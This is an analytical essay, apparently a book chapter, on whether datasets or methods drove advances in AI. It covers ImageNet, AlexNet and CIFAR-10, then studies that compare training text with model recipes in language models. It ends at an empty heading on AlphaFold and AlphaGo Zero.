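Banko and Brill varied the amount of text and kept their learners the same. Nobody ran such a controlled experiment for the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, because a much bigger dataset, a newly assembled method and faster chips had all arrived within a few years. Wissner-Gross and Morris both treat the dataset, ImageNet, as central to the breakthrough. A far smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, also contributed to the winning method.

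### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet in 2009. They wanted verified photographs for most English nouns, so they started from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups by kind. A husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of carnivore. They used these groups as categories and collected candidate pictures for each one from several image search engines, using queries in several languages. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture matched its category. In a sample of 80 categories, 99.7% of the images were correct, as Salaudeen and Hardt note in *ImageNot* (2024). By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

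ImageNet combined scale with checked labels and full-size photographs. Tiny Images, which other researchers had gathered from search engines, was larger, with 80 million pictures, but they measured only 32 by 32 pixels and nobody had checked the labels. Other datasets with reliable labels were much smaller. Researchers using Caltech 101, an early standard, typically trained on 15 to 30 images per category. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls data a "missing ingredient" of the 1990s and says that most researchers then worked with hundreds or a few thousand examples.

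The yearly ImageNet contest began in 2010 and used only part of the collection. It had 1,000 categories, none a subtype of another, and about 1.2 million training images. PASCAL VOC, the contest the organisers modelled it on, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images that year. The organisers collected new photographs for the test and kept the correct labels private, so teams had to submit their predictions to a server. They later released the labels for 2010, but not for the following years.

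The organisers also had to decide what counted as a right answer. A photograph may show several things, but each had only one official label, so a program could make five guesses and was marked correct if any of them matched. The top-5 error is the fraction of images it got wrong. Even with five guesses, a program can be marked wrong for reasonable answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of a dog sitting in a street, for which a program might guess two kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. All five are plausible, but the program fails if the official label is something else. By one estimate, about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. Anyone who entered the contest had to accept this definition of "recognising objects" as well as the photographs.

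### What was old and what was new in AlexNet

According to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), the 2010 winners of the ImageNet competition used support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates one category from another. These programs worked from hand-designed descriptions of the images. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that reached a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which still relied on hand-designed descriptions, got 26.2%.

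The 15.3% error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet's 15 million images. The fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's is the 16.4% given earlier, which came from five networks trained only on the contest's images. Adding two networks trained on about twelve times as many images lowered the error by roughly one percentage point, and some of that probably came from averaging more networks.

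*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky and colleagues, describes the network now known as AlexNet. A computing magazine reprinted the paper in 2017 with a new prologue. The network's two main ideas came from the 1980s. A convolutional network slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so it has far fewer weights to learn than a network that connects everything to everything. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error, so that the program can adjust it. The other parts were newer, and the team ran ablations on several of them.

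| Part of AlexNet | Status in 2012 | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional layers | Old idea, unusual size | Removing any one of them made results worse |
| Backpropagation | Old | The basis of all the training |
| Rectified linear units | Recent proposal by Nair and Hinton | Training ran several times faster |
| Two graphics chips | Known hardware, new code | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower than with a smaller network on one chip |
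| Local response normalisation | New variant | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Overlapping pooling | New variant | Top-5 error 0.3 points lower |
| Shifted and mirrored copies of images | Old | Without them the network overfitted badly |
| Dropout | Introduced in 2012 | Without it the network overfitted badly |

A rectified linear unit passes a positive signal on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output of older units levels off for large signals, which slows learning. Normalisation reduces a detector's output when neighbouring detectors respond strongly to the same spot, and pooling summarises small patches of the image. For each training example, dropout randomly switches off half the units in some layers, so that no unit can depend on particular others. Training a network of 60 million weights took five to six days on two gaming graphics chips.

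The three parts with a measured effect on top-5 error add up to 2.7 points, while AlexNet's lead over the runner-up was about 10. Effects measured in ablations can't simply be added, as the spam filter showed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the lead came from the network as a whole, which was deep, large enough to use a million images, and trainable by a small team within a week. Faster units and graphics chips mattered mainly because they made training such a network practical. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the older units.

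Some of these techniques also help without new data. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern techniques, including rectified linear units and dropout. The error fell by more than half with the same data and no extra compute. So the old networks were limited by their methods as well as by a lack of examples.

The 2012 result still depended on the dataset. Even 1.2 million images were too few for 60 million weights, and the network tended to overfit, meaning it memorised its training examples instead of learning general patterns. Dropout and the shifted copies helped compensate for the shortage of images. The copies multiplied the training set by 2,048, but they were so similar that they helped far less than new photographs would have. With the tens of thousands of images in earlier labeled datasets, a network of this size would presumably have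 overfitted too badly to be useful. Nobody on the team reported training it on, say, 20,000 ImageNet photographs and scoring it on the same test, though, so we lack one of the four results needed to divide the credit between the dataset and the method.

The inventors gave data a large share of the credit. In the 2017 prologue, they explain that deep networks had disappointed people in the 1980s because the networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". This explanation is credible partly because it takes some credit away from their own design. However, they don't say whether data or computation mattered more.

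The contest also produced a result that sceptics could not easily dismiss, an error rate ten points lower on a test set whose answers were hidden. According to the prologue, a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

### The smaller dataset behind the design

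CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It began as an attempt to clean up Tiny Images, which labelled each picture only with the noun used to search for it. In August 2008, Hinton had students go through the pictures at a summer school held by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funded his research programme. Krizhevsky and Rob Fergus, who helped create Tiny Images, wrote the labelling program. The students kept pictures with one dominant, easily recognised object.

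Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025) argue in *How small is big enough?* that CIFAR-10, a small dataset, was fundamental to the rise of deep learning. They interviewed seven people, surveyed researchers who had used the dataset, and analysed citations to about 28,000 papers.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in an interview that CIFAR-10 filled a gap between MNIST, the older set of handwritten digits, which was too easy, and ImageNet, which was very large. CIFAR-10 had real photographs but kept MNIST's ten classes and roughly its size, so researchers could use the same kinds of network. According to Bengio, they found tricks for training deeper networks on CIFAR-10 "that Alex was then able to apply to ImageNet". Fergus, who was also interviewed, was "not sure" that AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10, because going straight to ImageNet would have been so hard.

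CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. The 2012 ImageNet contest had 1.2 million, which AlexNet's team resized to 256 by 256. One pass through CIFAR-10 involves about 1/1,500 as many pixels, so someone with a new idea could plausibly find out the same day whether it worked.

Krizhevsky and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to demonstrate the speed of rectified linear units and to check normalisation, which cut the error of a four-layer network from 13% to 11%. Krizhevsky had earlier trained a two-layer network on the dataset using a graphics chip. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced dropout, also used CIFAR-10. But the AlexNet team ran most of its experiments on the images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, because the organisers had released the test answers. I think the team tried out several parts of the design on CIFAR-10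 and developed the complete design on ImageNet.

The interviews have limits. They took place in 2022, a decade after the event, and the seven interviewees did not include Hinton, Nair or Krizhevsky, who made the dataset. Five of the seven had links to the Canadian institute, which also helped to fund the research and where Geuna is a fellow. Souza and colleagues disclose the funding and the fellowship. Neither makes the recollections false, but most of these people had reason to like a story in which the institute's dataset was essential.

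### Who answered the survey

Souza and colleagues sent their survey to 3,033 researchers whose papers had used the CIFAR datasets. They got 295 complete replies and report a response rate of 9.4%. Of those who replied, 76% thought CIFAR-10 was very or extremely important for the development of deep learning. About 90% rated its availability, and the ease of comparing results on it, as very or extremely important reasons for choosing it, while 66% said the same of the number of images.

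The survey respondents had already chosen the dataset, and they were not asked to rate it against dropout or graphics chips. The oldest paper that put any of them on the mailing list dates from 2016, four years after AlexNet, so their answers are better evidence of what happened afterwards. The survey found that 65% of them first used CIFAR-10 as students, which the citation data could not show. A dataset small enough to run on a laptop can spread a method because students can learn the method on it.

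### What the citation figures compare

The statistical part covers 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that name at least one labeled dataset in their title, abstract or keywords. Souza and colleagues estimated a paper's expected citations from the dataset it used and other characteristics, such as the number of authors, the number of references, the field, the year and the share of authors who worked for companies. In their model, the logarithm of expected citations is a weighted sum of these characteristics, so a weight of 0.418 for using only CIFAR-10 multiplies expected citations by e^0.418, or 1.52, a gain of 52%.

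| Papers | Citations counted | 2010–2022 | 2010–2014 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | From patents | +52% | +100% | +44%* |
| CIFAR-10 only | From scientific papers | −3%* | +64% | −5%* |
| ImageNet | From patents | +25% | +161% | +7%* |
| ImageNet | From scientific papers | +47% | +81% | +47% |

\* The result is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The comparison group is papers that did not use CIFAR-10 in the CIFAR-10 rows, and papers that used neither dataset in the ImageNet rows.

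CIFAR-10 papers collected more scientific citations only in the early years, while ImageNet papers did so throughout. Souza and colleagues think the small dataset stayed useful in industry, where speed and cost matter more than advancing the science, which would explain the patent citations. This explanation may be right, but the patent result is fragile. The average paper in the sample had only 0.16 patent citations, so a 52% gain amounts to less than a tenth of a citation per paper. The result also stopped being significant when they counted every paper that mentioned CIFAR-10, including those that used other datasets.

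Figures like these can't show that datasets matter more than methods, because the study only compares papers that used one dataset with papers that used others. The sample leaves out papers whose purpose was to introduce a dataset. Most of the citations in it went to papers that trained a model on somebody else's data, and people may have cited those papers mainly for the model. A 47% gain for ImageNet papers could mean that ImageNet made research better, or that the best-equipped groups chose to work on it. Souza and colleagues call their study primarily descriptive and suggest that future work look for sudden outside changes in dataset availability, which would come closer to an experiment.

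They also removed the 23 most cited papers as outliers. One of these, with 95,139 citations, introduced ResNet, a 2015 network design. The most cited paper left in the sample has 2,279 citations, so the AlexNet paper can't be there either. Removing outliers is reasonable for estimating an average, but awkward for studying breakthroughs, because the breakthroughs are among the papers removed.

### Dividing the credit for the years after AlexNet

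Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, compared data and methods on the same scale. They collected 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, along with the compute and number of training images each had used. They then fitted a formula in which accuracy is the product of two factors between 0 and 1, one for compute and one for data. Each factor rises with the logarithm of the amount used and with the calendar year, since better algorithms get more out of the same resources.

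Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a compute factor of about 0.71 and a data factor of about 0.86 for AlexNet. Multiplying them gives a predicted accuracy of 61% for a single guess, close to the real figure. Taken literally, the formula implies that unlimited data would have raised AlexNet's accuracy to at most 71%, while unlimited compute could have raised it to 86%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against stretching the formula far beyond the models they fitted it to, but by this estimate compute limited AlexNet more than the number of images did, which helps explain why data gets a small share of the later progress.

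To divide the gain between two models, they used Shapley values, with the year, the compute and the data as the three causes.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a large vision Transformer | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101, a successor to ResNet | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

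Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the work, attributes roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The 10% measures something narrower than the value of a dataset, so it is not clear evidence against the view that data come first.

This comparison measures data only by the number of training images. ResNet-50 learned from the same images as AlexNet, so none of the improvement between them counts as a gain from data, although ImageNet made that progress possible and measurable. Cleaning up the labels without adding images would not count either. The comparison also starts with AlexNet, when ImageNet already existed, so it leaves out the jump from small labeled collections to a million photographs.

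Some of a larger dataset's contribution also counts as compute. Erdil and Besiroglu often estimated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them, so ten times the images with the same number of passes means ten times the compute. If the interviewees are right, the small CIFAR-10 dataset helped researchers find better designs faster, but in a formula fitted to ImageNet scores, those designs can only count as better algorithms.

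The figures in the algorithms column don't measure methods directly, because the formula contains only the year. Everything that improved with time, apart from compute and the number of images, therefore counts as algorithmic progress, including better software for graphics chips. The estimates are also imprecise. Better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months or so, but the 95% interval runs from four months to 25. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few models to estimate the effect of data without assuming in advance that it was modest. Their work dates from 2022, so it doesn't cover later image models.

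Still, data's share in the table rises from nothing to more than a quarter as the starting models get stronger and the later models train on far more images.

### Would another dataset have done as well?

Salaudeen and Hardt asked how much the field's progress depended on ImageNet in particular. They built a replacement, ImageNot, with the same number of classes and about the same number of images, but made it as different as they could in other ways. They took the classes from WordNet but excluded everything in ImageNet, so theirs include "cleats" and "batter" instead of breeds of terrier. The pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images. They used a language model that had never trained on ImageNet to select the images whose captions were closest to the dictionary definition of each class, and nobody checked the labels.

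They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to recent Transformers, from scratch. Because they knew what ranking to expect, they could have adjusted the settings until it appeared, even unintentionally. To prevent this, they gave every design the same tuning budget and widened the search only when a model failed to train at all.

The ranking was identical to ImageNet's. Accuracy was much lower, from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for the best model, against 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the relative gains were almost the same, with the best model about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, the gains on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the nine on CIFAR-10, the order held on average there too, although the best models were too close to separate reliably. This supports Fergus's comment in the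 interviews that results on CIFAR-10 carry over well to ImageNet.

Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that, for comparing models, there may be nothing special about ImageNet "other than its scale and diversity". This weakens the case for ImageNet's careful labels, which took up much of the work, but not the case for a large dataset, since ImageNot is just as large. They also mention earlier work in which model rankings did not carry over cleanly to smaller, older datasets.

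It is less clear that history would have gone the same way with ImageNot. The nine designs became famous because they did well on ImageNet, so a design that would have done well on ImageNot but poorly on ImageNet would have been forgotten and could not be among them. Nobody could have built ImageNot in 2009 anyway, because it needed billions of captioned web images, a language model to sort them, and CLIP, the image-and-text model used to filter the LAION-5B collection. Researchers in 2009 had search engines and people, so paying for human checking was the practical way to get a million usable labels.

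ImageNot was nearly as good as ImageNet for ranking models, but its noisy images were worse for training them. Salaudeen and Hardt took networks trained on each dataset, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on CIFAR-10. The networks trained on ImageNet did notably better.

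## Language models: better training data against better model recipes

One of the four results needed to divide the credit for AlexNet is missing, but for language models the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han reported a complete set in September 2026. They trained seven model recipes on seven collections of text, in every combination, with one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. A model recipe is the architecture, optimiser and training settings, without the data. At the largest scale they tried, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given test score 12.0-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

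### One unit for text and recipes

Both figures are compute-equivalent gains. Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the Transformer with the older LSTM, define this gain as a function of compute. If a new way of training, A′, performs as well with *C*/*f*(*C*) operations as the old way, A, does with *C*, then *f*(*C*) is the gain of A′ over A at *C* operations.

Suppose a model trained the old way answers 50% of a test's questions correctly after 10^19 FLOPs, and one trained the new way matches it after 2.5 × 10^18. Then *f*(10^19) is 4, because the old way needs four times the compute. Suppose also that with 10^20 FLOPs the old way scores 58%, which the new way reaches with 10^19. Then *f*(10^20) is 10. The gain depends on scale, so measuring it only at 10^19 would underrate the new way for larger models. If the improvement were scale-independent, *f* would have stayed at 4. Sometimes *f*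 has no value because the old way levels off below the new way's score, and no amount of compute closes the gap.

### Seven recipes on seven corpora

Patel and Han used recipes ranging from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They gave each combination compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. On a fixed budget, a larger model can be trained on less text, so they tried several sizes and kept the one that best predicted unseen text from the same corpus. Every model used the same tokenizer, which splits text into the word fragments (tokens) that a model processes. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

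Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.51 a year and better recipes by a factor of 1.24. Over six years, these compound to totals of 12.0 and 3.7. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because such gains multiply, counting doublings gives a fairer comparison. Text accounts for about 3.6 doublings and recipes for 1.9, a ratio of just under two.

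Patel and Han measured the newest recipe on the newest text directly and found that it needed about a fifteenth of the compute that the 2019 pair needed, a 1.57-fold saving each year for six years. That is about a third of the 44-fold saving predicted by multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. The gains from data and method therefore seem to overlap here, whereas in the earlier spam filter example new data and a new method helped more together than apart.

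Even so, Patel and Han call the two gains mostly independent. They fitted the scores of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs as the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect, which explained 88% of the variation. This is consistent with the shortfall because the sum is measured in test points and the factor of 15 in compute. If scores climb fast at small budgets and more slowly at larger ones, the newest pair loses its lead quickly as its budget shrinks. The check used only one training run per combination, so the remaining 12% mixes real interactions with noise.

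As before, the credit depends on the order of the changes. If better text comes first, starting from 2019, it gives a 12.0-fold gain, and the new recipe multiplies that by only 1.25. If the recipe comes first, it gives a 3.7-fold gain, and better text multiplies that by 4.0. Averaging the two orders in doublings (the Shapley value on this scale) gives a 7.0-fold gain for text and 2.1-fold for recipes, so text gets about 72% of the credit.

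Patel and Han expect the uncertainty about recipes to exceed their error bars, because results are sensitive to training settings and they tuned mainly one, the peak learning rate. They also think compute saved is the wrong measure of how much recipes contributed. Much of the work on models went into making huge training runs possible, by keeping the training signals stable, fitting long passages into memory and spreading the work over many chips. A test that stops at 10^19 FLOPs doesn't measure that contribution.

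### How web text got better

Most of these corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their makers first extract the readable text from each page, then filter out pages that look useless and remove duplicates. They may also use a trained classifier to score the remaining pages for quality, and mix in other sources, such as code or scientific papers. OpenWebText, the 2019 corpus, relied on Reddit users for the filtering. It contains about 9 billion tokens from pages they had linked to and upvoted.

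In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the steps used to build DCLM-Baseline, a more recent open corpus, to a random sample of Common Crawl and reported how much text remained after each step.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages that don't repeat too many of their own lines or phrases | 45.3% |
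| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Pages that pass all of these and some similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | What remains after deduplication and a quality classifier as well | 2.1% |

DCLM-Baseline keeps about 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its source archive. UltraFineWeb, the 2025 corpus in Patel and Han's experiment, is also heavily filtered web text. Filters for such corpora can include a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

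That kind of filter is itself a learned model, and finding out which text helps means training many test models, so better data depends a good deal on method and compute. Selecting better data also has a limit, since most of the seven corpora come from the same web archive, and Patel and Han note that one can only select so much from a fixed stock. They did not test text written by models or paid experts.

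### An account that leaves data out

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, swapped its parts one at a time for older ones, and measured the loss in compute efficiency. Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87, a newer optimiser by 1.67, a better way of marking word order by 1.44 and a newer activation function by 1.17.

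These gains overlapped too. When the team reverted four parts at once, including the normalisation and the word-order scheme, multiplying the separate gains predicted a loss of 3.55, but the measured loss was 1.33. For all the changes since the LSTM, the predicted loss was 21.7 and the measured loss was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because its parts no longer suit each other, so the test would overstate how much the modern engine contributes.

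They then included other researchers' estimates for improvements they couldn't easily test. These were a factor of about 1.6 for tokenizers, 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token, and 3 for better datasets. The combined factor was 75.8, far short of 22,000.

They traced most of the rest to scale. They estimate by extrapolation that the Transformer's 77-fold advantage over the LSTM at 2017 levels of compute grows to 352-fold at 2023 levels, because the LSTM's error falls more slowly as compute increases. Another factor of 3.7 comes from correcting a 2020 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. The rule favoured larger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion. Everything else they counted contributes a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360,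 which leaves a factor of 6.5 that might come from data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

That last possibility is serious because the team extrapolated from training runs of at most about 10^18 FLOPs to about 10^22. A 25% change in the difference between the two slopes can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930.

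Gundlach and colleagues included nothing for data in their total. They ran no experiments on it, and they left out the published estimates, a factor of 3 or less, which they judged highly uncertain. The limit of 3 comes from a large comparison by the DCLM-Baseline team, who trained models on older and newer corpora with 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs. Most of the older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another, though the team claimed a factor of 10 for its own corpus.

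| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2019–2025 | 2012–2023 |
| Starting point | GPT-2, a Transformer | An LSTM |
| Test | Ten sets of questions | Predicting text from one web corpus |
| Largest training run | 10^19 FLOPs | About 10^18 FLOPs, extrapolated to 10^22 |
| Gain from text | 12.0 | 3 or less, not in the total |
| Gain from recipes | 3.7 | 7.9 as measured, 3,360 as extrapolated |

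The two studies seem to conflict largely because they start at different points. Patel and Han begin in 2019, when the Transformer was already standard, so their comparison leaves out the largest method gain of the period. They also let every combination use its best model size, which removes the benefit of the Chinchilla correction. Where the studies overlap, Patel and Han credit recipes with more than Gundlach's team does, since 3.7 is well above the 1.33 penalty for using the older Transformer parts.

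Including an LSTM in Patel and Han's grid would probably have changed their main result. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that, at around 10^19 FLOPs, the Transformer was 20 to 50 times as efficient as the LSTM. That gain is larger than the gain from six years of better text at the same scale, although the two come from different kinds of test. The Chinchilla correction is hard to classify as data or method because it consisted of training smaller models on more text. Gundlach's team counts it as an algorithm.

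### What the test can detect

Patel and Han's own results show that the choice of test can change which recipe looks better. At 10^19 FLOPs, the recipe of NeoX, an open model newer than GPT-2, did worse than GPT-2's on the OLMES questions but better at predicting unseen text from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Some of this may be noise, and the NeoX gain required extrapolation.

Developers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Loss is precise and works well for comparing recipes trained on the same text, but it works badly for comparing corpora, because repetitive text is easy to predict and a model does best on text that resembles its training data. Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested every model on C4, an older web corpus, so their results could not show any gains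 from better data. The 22,000-fold estimate also comes from tests of how well models predict text. Better data might therefore have greatly improved what models can do while contributing little to either number.

The choice of benchmark questions also biases the comparison. In Patel and Han's experiment the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile's makers included medical papers, patents, court opinions and computer code for variety, but the OLMES questions are written in ordinary English prose. A benchmark of programming problems would probably have ranked the corpora differently, as Patel and Han acknowledge. So the gain of 12.0 partly measures how closely the makers of recent corpora have matched their text to the kind of question researchers ask.

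Loss also doesn't reflect what happens after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 (a loss of 0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on the index (137 against 149).

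Most of these jumps come from reinforcement learning, the second stage. It needs a training method, but also the automatically checked tasks that Morris counts as a source of data. Both studies above cover only the first stage, so they leave out progress in the second stage's methods and tasks.

### What changes at larger scale

A commercial training run can be a million times as large as Patel and Han's, and the ranking of corpora may be different at that scale. Mohri and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it gave better results than all five filtered versions once training had gone on long enough. Filtering leaves less text to train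 on, and a large model that has already been trained on the good pages many times gains more from a new bad page than from another repeat.

They took this to an extreme by adding pages with the words in random order. This made a small model worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without them, presumably because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" next to "Paris" often enough for the model to learn something.

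The experiment favours the unfiltered text in one respect, because its sample is far smaller than the real archive. The strictest filter kept only about 14 million tokens, too few for a large model to learn much from, while a filtered version of the whole archive would take much longer to exhaust. Mohri and colleagues repeated their comparison with larger samples and estimated that the unfiltered archive might overtake the RefinedWeb version at about 10^30 FLOPs. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the 10^30 estimate is right, filtering should still help commercial models, but by a shrinking margin.

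*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes the same reversal for models trained on captioned images. Keeping only the best 10% of a pool helped at first, but the advantage faded as training continued. After about 450 million training examples, the model had seen each selected image-caption pair around 32 times. With a pool ten times as large, the reversal might come much later.

Between 2019 and 2025 the corpora grew as well as being filtered more strictly, and their size should matter more at larger scale. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens of text for each parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A budget of 10^19 FLOPs then suits a model with roughly 290 million parameters and 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText is just large enough to supply. At 10^21 the model would need nearly 60 billion tokens, or more than six passes over OpenWebText. Researchers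 who studied repetition found that its value falls off after about four passes. Patel and Han's experiment therefore stops close to the point where the 2019 corpus runs short, and a larger experiment might show a bigger gain from data because of corpus size rather than filtering.

The gains from recipes probably grow with compute as well. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares Gundlach's factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs with two other estimates, of 7 at 10^22 FLOPs and 20 at 10^20. The two other teams disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it rises with compute. Nobody has published a grid like Patel and Han's at 10^22 FLOPs or above, so the balance between text and recipes in commercial models can only be extrapolated.

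### Whether better data counts as algorithmic progress

Forecasters usually split AI progress into more compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning whatever compute doesn't explain. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that the second label is misleading because most of that remainder is better data, and that compute, algorithms and data should be counted separately. Morris traces the big breakthroughs to new sources of data, while Millidge's claim covers the steady improvement between them.

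Millidge argues from experience rather than measurement. Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 and performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to training text that is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test models on, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. The big laboratories also pay for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell them labeled data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year.

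Millidge concedes that by "high quality" he means aligned with the capabilities developers want, which in practice often means the benchmarks. He suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, part of the progress came from problem framing, in which developers decided what the model should be good at, and from collecting text to match.

To settle the question, Millidge also proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute, and predicted that the data would matter more than the recipe. Patel and Han ran this experiment, and the prediction held at their scale.

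Anson Ho is more divided in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI. Ho prefers the term "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data, and guesses that it cuts the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a lower estimate of about sixfold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and Ho doubts that changes in architecture can explain that.

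Better data could explain some of this progress, and Ho's best example is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, its teacher, with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so some of the gain from model-generated data comes from uncounted compute. Ho is also unsure that distillation explains enough of the progress, since studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress.

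Ho's other explanation, which Gundlach and colleagues also propose, is that a few algorithms have benefits that grow with scale. This doesn't easily explain recent gains in capabilities, which came without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks data explains those gains better, and concludes that data and algorithms both matter but neither fully accounts for the numbers.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) divides the credit differently, using nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 for about $73 of computing. OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000. The essay attributes the 600-fold saving to a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, chosen to multiply to the known total by an author who has no experience of training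 language models. They are roughly consistent with Patel and Han's view that better text contributed more than better recipes after 2019.

Some readers took the Gundlach paper as support for Millidge, while others took it as a refutation because its algorithms accounted for all but a small factor of the 22,000-fold gain. One of its co-authors replied that the team claims neither. The gains are in loss, whose relation to useful abilities is poorly understood, and the gap in their total could have several causes. A footnote in the paper defines "training algorithms" as everything except compute, so better text would count as an algorithm, although the team kept the text the same throughout.

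Estimates of progress depend on the model chosen as the starting point, even when data is not in question. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year against an LSTM as compute budgets grow. Against an ordinary Transformer, the same series shows a constant factor of 2 and no yearly growth. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep an old innovation from counting as new progress year after year. A company that measured progress this way separately for its training text and its recipes would have better evidence on which contributes more than anything yet published.

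Kaplan's claim about the past few years is ambiguous in the same way. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says algorithmic progress has been so fast that it has dominated the growth in capabilities. In the outlet's account, Kaplan contrasts this progress with the compute used in a single training run and doesn't count data separately. If "algorithmic" means everything except that compute, as "software" does for Ho, it includes better text, and Kaplan and Millidge could both be right. If it means only recipes, the claim conflicts with Patel and Han's result, at least at small scale. It's unclear from the account which meaning Kaplan intends, so the claim is weak evidence on whether data or method matters more.

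Kaplan adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may therefore have learned from text that took much additional compute to produce.

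## AlphaFold and AlphaGo Zero: how much rested on the method

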